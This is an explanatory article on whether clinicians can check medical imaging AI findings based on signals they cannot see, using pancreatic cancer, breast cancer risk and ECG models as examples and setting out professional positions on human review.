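# Can clinicians verify AI findings they cannot see? Human oversight of medical imaging AI

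## How an AI reads a scan and what it means to check its output

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses pictures of the body, such as X-rays, mammograms, and CT and MRI scans. For each patient, it may output a score, a label, a marked region or a draft report. Most of it belongs to radiology, the specialty that interprets such images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before they go on sale, had listed 1,614 authorisations of AI-enabled devices by June 2026. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,230 of them under radiology.

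The usual safeguard is a clinician who checks the software's output before it affects the patient's care. *Role of AI in clinical decision-making*, an analysis of FDA approvals, found that 52% of the devices required the user to confirm or approve the output. This safeguard depends on the clinician being able to tell whether the output is right. If the software reports a broken wrist, the clinician can look at the X-ray. But some newer tools pick out signs of disease, or of future disease, in scans that trained readers (the clinicians who interpret images, usually radiologists) call normal. A reader who goes back to such a scan may not be able to see what the tool detected.

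Verification means checking whether a particular output is correct before acting on it. Human oversight is the broader duty to supervise a tool in use, and it includes the power to disregard or stop it. A hospital could in principle oversee a tool whose individual outputs nobody can verify, but people disagree about whether that would be good enough.

### From pixels to a flag

A digital scan is a grid of numbers. Each number gives the brightness of one pixel, and on a CT scan the brightness shows how strongly that bit of tissue absorbed the X-rays. An image model is, in effect, a very long formula that takes in the grid and returns a score. It has millions of adjustable values, called weights. Before training, the weights are usually more or less random, so the scores are useless.

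Developers then train the model on scans for which they already know the answer, labelled, for example, 1 for "cancer" and 0 for "no cancer". The training program runs a batch of scans through the formula and measures how far each score is from its label. It calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this batch by batch, going through the whole collection many times. Nobody tells the model what a tumour looks like, so any pattern in the pixels that helps to predict the label can end up in the weights. These patterns can include ones with no medical connection to the disease, which researchers call shortcuts, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images.

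What a model learns therefore depends on where its labels come from. If radiologists outline lung nodules and the developer trains on their outlines, the model learns to reproduce what radiologists can see. The developer can also label old scans by what happened to the patients afterwards, which doesn't require a radiologist to have noticed anything in the scans. Allix5, which Clairity markets as Clairity Breast, was trained on such outcomes. It uses an ordinary screening mammogram to compute the probability that a woman will be diagnosed with breast cancer within five years. In its authorisation order, the FDA (2025) requires developers of such software to separate the people who go on to have the disease by a stated date from those who do not. According to Innolitics, which publishes summaries of FDA records, the training set held 485,746 exams from 22 clinical sites.

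To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, and the software or the clinic flags every patient at or above it. The radiology news site AuntMinnie, in *NCCN updates breast cancer screening guidelines*, reported that the 2026 guideline of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres, counts a five-year breast cancer risk of 1.7% or more from AI mammogram analysis as increased risk. The guideline ties that category to extra imaging and steps to reduce risk. Two women with scores of 1.6% and 1.8% fall on different sides of the threshold even though their scores are almost the same. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the women who will develop cancer but also flag more of those who will not, and only a better model can improve both rates at once.

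### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a tool examines 1,000 patients, of whom 10 have the disease.

| | With the disease | Without the disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Suppose a tool tests 1,000 people, 10 of whom have the disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags. If it flags 9 of the 10, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. If it clears 891 of the 990, its specificity is also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, which here is 9 of 108, or about 8%. Eleven out of twelve flags are wrong because people without the disease far outnumber those with it.

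In an emergency department where 237 of every 1,000 patients had the condition, about 74% of the same tool's flags would be correct, a far higher share with no change to the software. The same effect appears in practice. Over more than 15 months of routine use, one of the three products for detecting bleeding inside the skull in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* flagged 264 of 283 scans with a bleed and 60 of 788 without. Its sensitivity was 93%, its specificity 92% and its positive predictive value 81%, in a group where more than a quarter of the scans showed a bleed.

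Sensitivity can mislead when quoted without specificity. *Artificial intelligence in emergency trauma perioperative management* describes a comparison of three fracture detectors on 1,210 emergency patients. All three had sensitivities between 90% and 93%. But two had specificities above 90%, while the third, Rayvolve, had 70%, which means roughly three or four times as many false alarms.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarises how well a model's scores rank patients, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. For Allix5, Innolitics reports an AUC of 0.70 on 77,511 test exams, against a target of more than 0.64. This means that in about three of every ten such pairs, the woman who stayed free of cancer had the higher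 score. The scores are therefore useful for sorting a population into higher-risk and lower-risk groups, but they are weak evidence about any one woman. The AUC also does not measure calibration, which is whether about 3 in 100 women with a predicted risk of 3% develop cancer. The FDA requires developers to test calibration separately.

### Four ways to check an output

Most people think of checking an AI's output as rereading the image. This works only if a trained reader can recognise the finding, at least once someone has pointed to it or raised the suspicion. Rereading gives an answer within minutes, in time for the clinician to act on it.

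A reader can also inspect the explanation that many tools provide with their output, such as a saliency map, a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of the image influenced the result. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify that the answer is correct. For example, a user told only that a maze has a solution must solve it or trust the software, but a user shown the path can trace it. In their table of 29 earlier results, explanations permitted this kind of check in five, and only in those five did people with explanations clearly do better than either the people or the AI alone. They count medical applications among the tasks where the usual explanations do not permit it. None of the 29 results involved a radiologist reading a scan, so for imaging this is still a well-motivated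 prediction rather than a finding.

The third way to check a finding is to use evidence from outside the image. A confirmatory test, such as an MRI or a biopsy, must be able to detect the disease at its current stage, and a biopsy also needs a location to sample. Results take hours to weeks. Where no such test exists, the clinician can wait to see whether the disease appears, but this may take years and lets any disease grow in the meantime. Waiting is therefore not verification in the strict sense, because the clinician must decide whether to act before the answer comes. For a risk score, the answer may never come. If a woman with a predicted risk of 3% stays healthy, that does not show the prediction was wrong, because 97 of every 100 women with a perfectly accurate score of 3% also stay healthy. Checking whether the scores are accurate requires outcomes from a large group of such women.

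The remaining option is to rely on the tool's measured record, such as its sensitivity and specificity in earlier patients. A usable record needs known outcomes, patients who resemble the hospital's own, and continued measurement after the tool goes into service. This record is available before the scan, but it describes outputs only in aggregate. Each of the 108 flagged patients in the table has the same 8% chance of being flagged correctly, and the record can't be used to identify the nine who were.

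The FDA relies heavily on this kind of evidence for Allix5 and its successors. It requires validation on data independent of the training set, results broken down by subgroup and imaging equipment, and a plan for monitoring performance in use. Evidence for other tools can be very limited. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found registered trials for 0.3% of cleared radiology tools.

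### Four senses of "invisible"

People who say a doctor "cannot see" what an AI has found may be describing any of at least four situations, and the usefulness of a second look depends on which one.

Sometimes the radiologist overlooked a visible finding. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* shows a head scan on which the radiologist described a shrunken brain and small-vessel disease but missed a small bleed beneath the brain's outer lining. The software marked part of the bleed, though it misidentified the type. Once a visible finding has been marked, a radiologist can easily check it. Such lapses are one reason to pair people with software. According to the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), human errors often come from perception, fatigue or distraction, while AI errors often come from unfamiliar data or missing context,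 so people and software make only some of the same errors.

A sign can also be visible on a scan but go unrecognised because nobody has learned what it means. In the first hours of some strokes, a thin band of grey matter called the insular ribbon loses its sharp edge on CT. Hospitals had been scanning stroke patients since the 1970s, but nobody published a description of the sign until 1990. Before then, a radiologist could have looked directly at it and called the scan normal. If an AI finding rests on a sign that clinicians haven't learned, they can't confirm it by looking at the scan again, but they may be able to after training.

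Some signals are spread over the whole image and have no specific location. In *FDA authorizes first AI platform for breast cancer prediction* (2025), Clairity's chief executive, Jeff Luber, told HealthDay that the software predicts cancer from "patterns in breast tissue, in an otherwise normal screening". Each patch of that tissue may be visible, but a radiologist cannot point to one patch as the signal or work out a risk such as 2.3% by looking at the image.

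Finally, a signal may be too faint for a person to see, even with more training or a longer look. A CT scan typically stores about 4,000 levels of grey, far more than a person can tell apart on a screen, and software can average over thousands of pixels to detect a difference that noise hides from the eye. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, a guide for practising radiologists, describes programs that extract hundreds of numerical features "beyond human perception" from scans. Such features show some promise for predicting a tumour's genotype, which no one would expect to see in an image.

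An imperceptible signal, as defined here, is information in an image that predicts disease but that trained readers cannot use by looking. The term covers the last two senses, and the unlearned sign until readers learn it. When an AI flags a normal-looking scan and gives no further information, clinicians cannot tell which sense applies or whether the flag is a false alarm.

### The easy case and the hard case

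An AI finding is easiest to check when the reader can see it on the scan. If the AI circles an area on a chest CT, the reader can look inside the circle, judge whether it shows a small round spot or a blood vessel seen end-on, and accept or reject the mark. The reader and the AI can also each catch what the other misses. In *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, one reader tended to miss faint, hazy nodules and those near the centre of the lung, whereas one of the two AI products did worse on masses of 30 millimetres or more, which are large enough for a person to catch. Even visible findings can be hard to judge. Charles Kahn, who edits the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, described the reader's doubt to Knowable Magazine: "Is that really an abnormality, or am I missing something". Readers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency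 to accept an automated suggestion over one's own evidence.

An AI finding is hard to check when the flagged organ looks normal, such as a pancreas on a CT scan that a radiologist has already reported as clear. A reader who looks at the scan again still sees a normal pancreas. This would be expected whether the flag is false or it is true but based on a signal people can't see, so the second look barely changes the probability that the flag is correct.

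An AI finding without a marked location can still be easy to check if the scan shows something a reader could find. For example, triage software, which moves urgent scans up the reading list, typically flags a whole head scan for a suspected bleed without marking the spot, and the radiologist then looks for the bleed.

Breast cancer risk software is the clearest example now in clinical use of AI whose output clinicians can't verify by looking at the scan again, and the FDA has in effect accepted this. It states that clinicians should consider the output of one such program, Allix5, after the radiologist has finished interpreting the mammogram, and the label must warn that the output is "not intended to guide interpretation of imaging exams". Clinicians can still judge the output by the software's measured performance, further tests, and whether the patient later develops cancer.

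Easy cases are much more common than hard ones. In *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices*, Carey reported a classification of 736 distinct devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2024. About 86% of them analyse data. Of that group, 65% measure or outline features, for example by tracing an organ and computing its volume, and a reader can usually see whether an outline follows the edge of a liver. Another 13% do triage, while detection, diagnosis and the two combined each made up less than 8%. These proportions are only a rough guide to what hospitals use, because no public register counts tools by how much they are used and, as Alshahrani stresses, authorisation does not mean adoption.

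Radiologists' accounts of their own practice fit this. The small sample of 16 interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* most often mentioned tools that find lesions on mammograms, abnormalities on chest X-rays and nodules on lung CT. *AI Revolution in Radiology, Radiation Oncology and Nuclear Medicine* likewise describes detection as the most widely implemented use. But a single product can produce some outputs that are easy to check and others that are hard. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026) assessed lung nodule software on the European market against six tasks, including detecting a nodule and estimating its risk of malignancy. A reader can confirm by eye that the nodule is there, but not that its risk is 12% rather than 6%.

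Hard cases are few and recent, but increasing. The FDA created the device class for predicting future breast cancer in May 2025. Imaging Technology News (2026) reported the first clinical patient to receive a Clairity score in February 2026. In November the FDA cleared a second company's product, DeepHealth's Mammo Risk. Hall (2026) reported in *Mammography News* that it estimates three-, four- and five-year risk and also works on 3D mammograms, which DeepHealth says are available at more than 90% of US mammography facilities. More products may follow quickly, because they can enter an existing class by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Alshahrani found that one new class for stroke triage software, created in 2018, had led to 85 further clearances by mid-2026.

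## Disease signals that AI finds in scans doctors read as normal

### The pancreas before a tumour appears

Pancreatic cancer is the best-documented example of AI detecting disease in scans that radiologists had reported as normal. Doctors usually find this cancer only after it has spread, and fewer than 15% of US patients survive five years. Some patients had an abdominal CT scan for another reason in the years before their diagnosis, and researchers can study these prediagnostic scans. *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting* (Mukherjee, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes REDMOD (Radiomics-based Early Detection Model), a program from the US hospital group Mayo Clinic, built to tell these scans apart from scans of people who stayed free of the disease.

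The team collected 219 prediagnostic scans, taken 3 to 36 months before diagnosis, and 1,243 control scans from people who still had no pancreatic cancer three years later. According to BMJ Group, whose journal *Gut* published the study, 56 of the 219 scans were taken more than two years before diagnosis. The researchers matched controls to cancer patients by age, sex and scan date, but the match was loose, with cancer patients averaging 69 years old and controls 64. They built the model on 969 scans, 156 of them prediagnostic, and tested it on the other 493 (63 prediagnostic and 430 control).

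REDMOD starts by outlining the pancreas. A neural network marks which pixels in each slice of the CT scan belong to the organ, so nobody has to trace it by hand.

The software then takes measurements inside the outline, an approach called radiomics. Some describe brightness, such as its average, and others describe texture, such as how often a bright pixel lies next to a dark one. Many are taken from copies of the scan processed with wavelet filters, which separate coarse variation from fine grain. The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans* reports 968 measurements per scan. During development, the team cut these to 40 by keeping measurements that separated cancer scans from controls and dropping those that mostly repeated one another. Of those 40, 36 came from filtered images, and a version of the model without filtering did worse, with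 an AUC of 0.74 compared with 0.82.

A classifier turns the 40 numbers into a score. It combines logistic regression, which adds up the numbers after weighting each one, with gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The training scans contained about five controls for every cancer, so a model could have scored well by classifying nearly everyone as healthy. To prevent this, the team added artificial cancer cases made by blending the measurements of real ones. The default threshold is set to maximize the sum of sensitivity and specificity.

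The model's flag applies to the whole pancreas. Its designers had no visible tumour to outline, so they built it to assess the entire gland (Hall, 2026, *Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection*).

### REDMOD against two radiologists

Two abdominal radiologists read the test scans without knowing what had happened to the patients.

| | REDMOD | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged, all test scans | 73.0% | 38.9% |
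| Cancers flagged, more than two years before diagnosis | 68.0% | 23.0% |
| Controls cleared | 81.1% | 92.2% |

The specificity figures need some care because they come from different sources. The study's abstract gives REDMOD's specificity only for two outside collections of scans from people without the cancer, 81.3% (n = 539) and 87.5% (n = 80). The 81.1% for the main test set appears in The ASCO Post, and the radiologists' 92.2% appears in Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier*. REDMOD's sensitivity is also uncertain because the test included only 63 cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 60.0% to 78.7%.

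REDMOD was probably better than these two radiologists, but not nearly twice as good, as most news reports concluded. Those reports compared the two sensitivities, but the radiologists wrongly flagged only about 8% of the controls, while REDMOD flagged 19%. A fairer comparison would set REDMOD's threshold so that it also cleared 92.2% of controls. If its scores followed bell curves of equal width in the two groups, an AUC of 0.82 would give a sensitivity of about 45% at that threshold. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since the same assumption predicts 66% at the threshold where REDMOD actually reached 73%.

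A flag from a radiologist was stronger evidence of cancer than a flag from REDMOD. The radiologists flagged cancer scans five times as often as control scans, compared with about four times as often for REDMOD.

The test set also had a much higher rate of cancer than a clinic would see. About one scan in eight came from a patient who later developed cancer, and at that rate about 36% of REDMOD's flags were correct. In a group where 1% of patients will develop the disease within three years, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 26 false alarms for every cancer caught. For this reason, the review *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* (2026) argues that developers must report performance at the disease rate of the intended patients. REDMOD's senior author, Ajit Goenka, told GI & Hepatology News that nobody has yet tested the model at that rate (*AI model flags pancreatic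 cancer on CT*). The study was retrospective, meaning the researchers ran the software on stored scans whose outcomes were already known. Mayo Clinic is now moving to a prospective study, which will follow patients after their scans.

### Hidden or merely missed?

All the prediagnostic scans in the study had originally been reported as normal, but the two radiologists flagged 39% of them. If they had been guessing, they would have flagged these scans at the same rate as the control scans, about 8%. The difference means that in roughly three out of ten cancers, they must have responded to something real in the image.

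This seems to conflict with the description of these cancers as invisible. According to GI & Hepatology News, the team calls a cancer "visually occult" if experts find no distinct mass even when they look again. But early pancreatic cancer can cause other changes, such as a slightly widened duct or shrinkage in part of the gland, and the two radiologists may have noticed these. They probably also looked more carefully than a busy radiologist whose patient came in with kidney stones. For this part of the 63 cancers, the original reader missed something that another trained reader could use.

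The rest of the result is harder to explain by readers overlooking something. REDMOD flagged about 46 of the 63 cancers and the average radiologist flagged about 24 or 25, so REDMOD flagged at least 21 that a typical reader in the study did not. Luck accounts for some of these, since a model that flags 19% of healthy people would also flag about 12 of 63 scans that contained no signal. Even so, REDMOD was using information that these two readers weren't. It is less clear whether better readers would have used it. BMJ Group describes the pair as experienced, but Hall reports that they had three years of practice after residency.

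It is also uncertain what REDMOD detects. If it were responding to a growing tumour, its sensitivity should rise as diagnosis approaches. Sensitivity was 68% more than two years before diagnosis, 75% between one and two years before, and still 75% in the final year, though these groups are too small to rule out a real rise. The figures would also fit a long-standing condition of the gland that makes cancer more likely. Such a condition could also explain why REDMOD gave the same answer on 90–92% of repeat scans. BMJ Group presents this consistency as a sign that the changes reliably indicate later disease, but a false alarm with a stable cause would repeat just as consistently. The study calls what it detected "stage 0" cancer, but that label is based on what happened to the patients later, since they had normal reports and no diagnosis at the time. Anyone acting on a flag needs to know whether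 it indicates a tumour or a predisposition, because a biopsy can find a small cancer but not a predisposition.

*Potential of artificial intelligence in the risk stratification for and early detection* reports that an earlier model from the same group reached an AUC of 0.98, against 0.66 for radiologists, on scans in which people had outlined the pancreas by hand. The model's test set held 45 prediagnostic scans and 83 controls, according to the review *Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma (PDAC)*. REDMOD outlines the organ automatically and was tested on a larger set with a smaller share of cancers, so its lower AUC of 0.82 is more believable.

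### Breast cancer risk in a clear mammogram

Mammography offers much larger groups of patients, because screening programmes X-ray the same healthy women every year or two and record who develops cancer. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained Mirai, the best-known academic risk model, on about 210,000 mammograms from one Boston hospital and published it in 2021. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports that Mirai's concordance index, a measure similar to the AUC, was between 0.76 and 0.81 in early tests in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan.

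Later comparisons have produced lower figures. The review *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes one in which Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.61 for Tyrer-Cuzick, a conventional model based on facts such as family history. In 2026, AuntMinnie's *AI model predicts 10-year breast cancer risk* reported AUCs of 0.63 and 0.64 for Mirai in three groups of women, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for a newer model predicting invasive cancers. In the Swedish group, the tenth of women with the highest Mirai scores accounted for 24% of the cancers, about the same as with Tyrer-Cuzick. The newer model's top tenth accounted for 33%, so two-thirds of the cancers still arose in women with lower scores.

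BRAIx, an Australian AI score, predicts breast cancer risk from routine mammograms. Its developers used mammograms from nearly 400,000 women to build it and tested it on almost 96,000 others. HospiMedica's *AI Tool Predicts Breast Cancer Risk Years Ahead Using Routine Mammograms* reports that nearly one in ten women with scores in the top 2% had a cancer diagnosis within four years of an all-clear. This is a high rate for women with a normal result, but more than nine in ten of these high-risk women had no such diagnosis in that time.

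Radiologists don't normally estimate five-year cancer risk by eye, so there is no direct human score to compare with the AI's predictions. The nearest equivalent is their visual grade of breast density, the proportion of dense tissue, which is itself a risk factor. *Mammography Study Suggests Deep Learning Model Offers More Accurate Risk Stratification* (Hall, 2026) describes a retrospective comparison using 123,091 mammograms from 67,019 women, in which the deep learning model Mirai was 18% more accurate than density grades at predicting cancer within five years. Density grades also vary between radiologists (AJMC, 2026). Radiologists can therefore see some of the risk information in a mammogram, but they measure it only roughly.

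There are also signs that risk models partly detect cancers that are already there. The comparison that gave Mirai an AUC of 0.67 included three programs built only to find existing cancers, and these predicted five-year risk almost as well, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.65. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (2026), researchers ran Mirai on new mammograms as soon as staff had taken them and flagged the top tenth by one-year risk. From past data, they expected radiologists to find about 60 cancers per 1,000 women in that tenth, compared with around five per 1,000 in US screening as a whole. Many of the highest scores evidently belong to women whose cancer a radiologist can find at the same visit. The study used a risk model prospectively, but its aim was to give women faster results, and the scores did not guide the reading of the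 images.

The best argument that AI detects signs doctors cannot see comes from following scores over time. A study in the journal *Radiology* found that the scores of women who later developed cancer began to rise as early as six years before diagnosis, while those of cancer-free women stayed flat. RSNA's *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores Over Time* shows one patient whose five-year risk score was 2.0 in 2015, 3.4 in 2019, 3.6 in 2021 and 15.3 in 2022. In DI Europe's *AI Mammogram Risk Scores May Improve Long-Term Breast Cancer Risk Assessment*, Constance Lehman, who co-wrote the study, calls the signals "invisible to the human eye". Lehman now heads Clairity, which markets Allix5. The steep rise in the last two years is weak evidence for her claim, because a small tumour gradually becoming visible would also cause it. The slow rise in the years before that is harder to explain this way.

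*Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* tested Mirai and three company models on UK screening mammograms that readers had passed as negative. Under the researchers' agreements with the companies, the paper does not name the model behind each result, so hospitals choosing among these products may find published comparisons like this one frustrating.

### Heart disease in an electrocardiogram

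An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, usually for ten seconds. It is not an image, but it is a useful comparison because researchers have tested AI that reads ECGs in randomised trials as well as on stored data, and because a standard test, the echocardiogram, can confirm or rule out most of what the AI flags. An echocardiogram is an ultrasound scan that shows the heart's valves and measures the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. A low ejection fraction means a weak heart.

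EchoNext, from Columbia University and NewYork-Presbyterian, checks an ordinary ECG for several kinds of structural heart disease. In a test with 13 cardiologists, it was 77% accurate. The cardiologists were 64% accurate on their own and 69% accurate when they could see the AI's output, according to NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection*. Pierre Elias, who led the project and has read more than 10,000 ECGs, told Physics World that he cannot look at a tracing and "see what an AI model is seeing". But the signal is partly visible here too, because cardiologists know some signs of structural disease, such as the tall waves a thickened heart muscle can produce.

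According to Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval*, the developers then ran EchoNext on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram, without their doctors' knowledge. EchoNext flagged 9% of them. Over the following year, 55% of the flagged patients had an echocardiogram as part of their ordinary care, and nearly three-quarters of those scans showed disease, about twice the usual rate. Columbia calculates that scanning everyone flagged might have added about 2,000 diagnoses. This assumes that the unscanned patients were just as likely to be ill, which is doubtful because doctors tend to order echocardiograms for people with symptoms.

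In one case, a 45-year-old man came to an emergency department with breathlessness. His chest X-ray was normal, and the staff treated him for asthma and sent him home. EchoNext, which was running as part of a trial, rated him high-risk. An echocardiogram then showed advanced heart muscle disease, and he received a transplant six months later. NewYork-Presbyterian, which reported the case, has invested in the company that Elias founded to sell the tool, and a single case cannot show how often the tool's flags are right.

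Outside tests of these models are scarcer. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, ran a publicly released version, EchoNext-Mini, on 45,878 patients at another hospital. Its AUC for any structural disease was 0.79, slightly below the 0.82 on its own test data, but its calibration for individual conditions was poor. For a leaking aortic valve, the average predicted probability was 37%, but only 1.5% of patients had one. Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, cite a team that wanted to compare 51 published models for detecting weak hearts but could obtain only four.

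The randomised evidence concerns low ejection fraction. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 13,631 inpatients in Taiwan, in which doctors received alerts about high-risk ECGs only for patients in the intervention group. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) pooled this trial with one from the United States and one from Nigeria. AI screening led to 36% more new diagnoses, or one extra for every 204 people screened. In the two trials where doctors decided who had an echocardiogram, AI screening increased diagnoses without clearly increasing the number of echocardiograms. Among flagged patients who had one, about 20% in the US trial and 34% in Taiwan had a low ejection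 fraction. The pooled study's grading table rates the certainty of the main result as low, partly because doctors could not be blinded to the alerts, but its text elsewhere calls the certainty high.

These prospective results show that doctors can use a signal they can't read when they have a good second test. They don't yet show that patients live longer or stay out of hospital, and Bollmann and colleagues note that about half of the flagged patients in the US and Taiwanese trials had no follow-up. They also cite an early study in which people with a positive AI result but a normal echocardiogram were more likely than others to develop a weak heart later, so some apparent false alarms may have been early warnings.

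### Signals with a known answer

When a model predicts a future cancer, people can always argue about what was present on the day of the scan. Some experiments avoid this problem by having a model predict something researchers can look up. The classic example is *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, published in 2018 by Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google. Their model used photographs of the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, to distinguish men from women with an AUC of 0.97 and to estimate age to within about three years on average. Eye doctors had examined retinas for more than a century without being able to tell a patient's sex from them. Although the study used existing photographs, patients' records supplied the correct answers, so the result is strong evidence that a medical image can hold information no trained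 reader was using. Models that recognise patients' race from X-rays are another example. The Google model was less accurate at predicting disease, with an AUC of 0.70 for a heart attack, stroke or similar event within five years.

A more recent study of brain tumours compared AI directly with people. Before some MRI scans, staff inject a contrast agent containing the metal gadolinium. Parts of many tumours then light up, or "enhance", which helps surgeons plan an operation. Some patients can't safely have the injection because of an allergy or poor kidney function. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could tell from scans taken without contrast which tumours would enhance. They used stored scans and checked the model's predictions against each patient's own contrast scan.

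Eleven consultant radiologists from London hospitals each judged 100 cases. They recognised 80% of the enhancing tumours, but they also expected enhancement in almost half of the cases that had none. The model had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 73%. Its AUC was 0.91, while the radiologists averaged 0.73 and the best of them reached 0.87. So radiologists could detect some of the signal, but they had no shared method for finding it. They agreed with one another only modestly (a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The more experienced radiologists were not clearly more accurate, though eleven people are too few to settle that.

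Everyone could see the tumour in these brain scans, whereas the pancreas in the REDMOD study looked normal. Only one property of the tumour was hidden. A doctor can check any prediction within minutes by giving the injection, except in patients who can't have it, for whom the prediction would be most useful.

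## Four answers to whether clinicians can oversee such outputs

Doctors and researchers who accept that AI can use signals human readers can't perceive still disagree about what a hospital should do with the results. Some want a clinician to check every output. Others would allow only models whose reasoning a clinician can inspect. A third group would test each tool thoroughly and rely on its record, and a fourth would let the tool act alone on limited tasks. Many people combine these positions, but each rests on different assumptions, and imperceptible signals are a problem for all four positions.

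### A clinician should check every output

Radiology's professional bodies mostly take this position. RANZCR (2024), the college that represents radiologists in Australia and New Zealand, insists that people stay involved in decisions "no matter how advanced the AI". The FDA's rule for software that finds and characterises abnormalities makes a similar assumption. In the text that Innolitics reproduces, such software does not replace "a complete clinician's review", which can draw on the patient's history and on the rest of the image. The argument has four steps:

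1. A clinician knows things the software does not, such as the patient's symptoms, history and earlier scans.
2. Clinicians and software make partly different errors, so each can catch some of the other's.
3. Someone has to answer for the decision, and software cannot.
4. So a clinician should review each output before it affects care, and should have the power to reject it.

Good evidence supports the second premise. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a study in routine breast screening in which two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, and an AI product then examined the ones they had both cleared. An arbitrator made the final decision on any it flagged. This extra step found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with few additional recalls.

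For the third premise, HealthManagement (2026) notes that most legal systems still hold clinicians responsible, and concludes that radiologists must be able to accept, reject or override an output. Radiologists seem to agree. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America wrote to the FDA to oppose autonomous AI for the time being. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Leaders Urge Proceeding with Caution with Autonomous AI* quotes a survey from their letter, in which 95% of radiologists who used AI said they would not use it without a physician's check. However, only 30% of radiologists used AI clinically then, and the tools have changed a lot since.

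The College has since written the same assumption into its guidance. At its annual meeting, its council approved a practice parameter for imaging AI, a non-binding guide to good practice, according to the American College of Radiology's *JACR publishes Assess-AI technical framework for ongoing monitoring of clinical Imaging AI* (2026). The version put to the council, *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, defines a qualified user as a licensed physician who could provide the equivalent service without the AI and can assess whether its output is valid. An earlier College draft called for the ability to interpret medical images unaided, rather than to provide the equivalent service.

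A radiologist easily qualifies to use software that detects bleeding in the brain. But no radiologist could produce Allix5's risk estimates unaided, so on a strict reading nobody is qualified to use it. The drafters probably had other tools in mind, since their examples cover detection, triage, diagnosis and measurement but not risk prediction.

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) is a joint statement by five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. The societies expect AI decisions in imaging to need human co-supervision for some time. They ask hospitals to estimate four things for each kind of error: how often it happens, how likely staff are to notice it, how likely they are to correct it once they notice, and how much harm it does if it goes uncorrected.

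The second of these matters most here. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors, and staff notice 80% of them and correct 90% of those. They correct 72, and the other 28 reach patients. If staff cannot notice any, all 100 reach patients, even if a radiologist has signed off every output. Brady and colleagues say that users typically catch a tool's mistakes about individual patients before they finalise a report. That is plausible when a tool marks a bleed, which users can check on the scan, but not when it flags a pancreas that looks normal to them.

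Checking can also do harm. If a hospital used REDMOD, the pancreas model, and let radiologists reject any flag they could not confirm by eye, it would act only on cancers that both the software and the radiologists detected. Its sensitivity could not exceed the radiologists' 39% unless the flag helped them see something new. The hospital would have fewer false alarms, but it would miss the extra cancers it bought the software to find. If the radiologists instead accepted flags they could not confirm, their check would add very little.

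Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people overseeing any AI system can correct its errors only if they can detect them. Badly designed oversight, they argue, creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they could not have prevented.

Defenders of universal checking reasonably reply that a clinician can check a good deal without seeing the signal. REDMOD draws its own outline of the pancreas, and a radiologist can see whether the outline wrongly includes part of the bowel. Brady and colleagues suggest looking for artefacts, flaws in the image that would interfere with the software's measurements.

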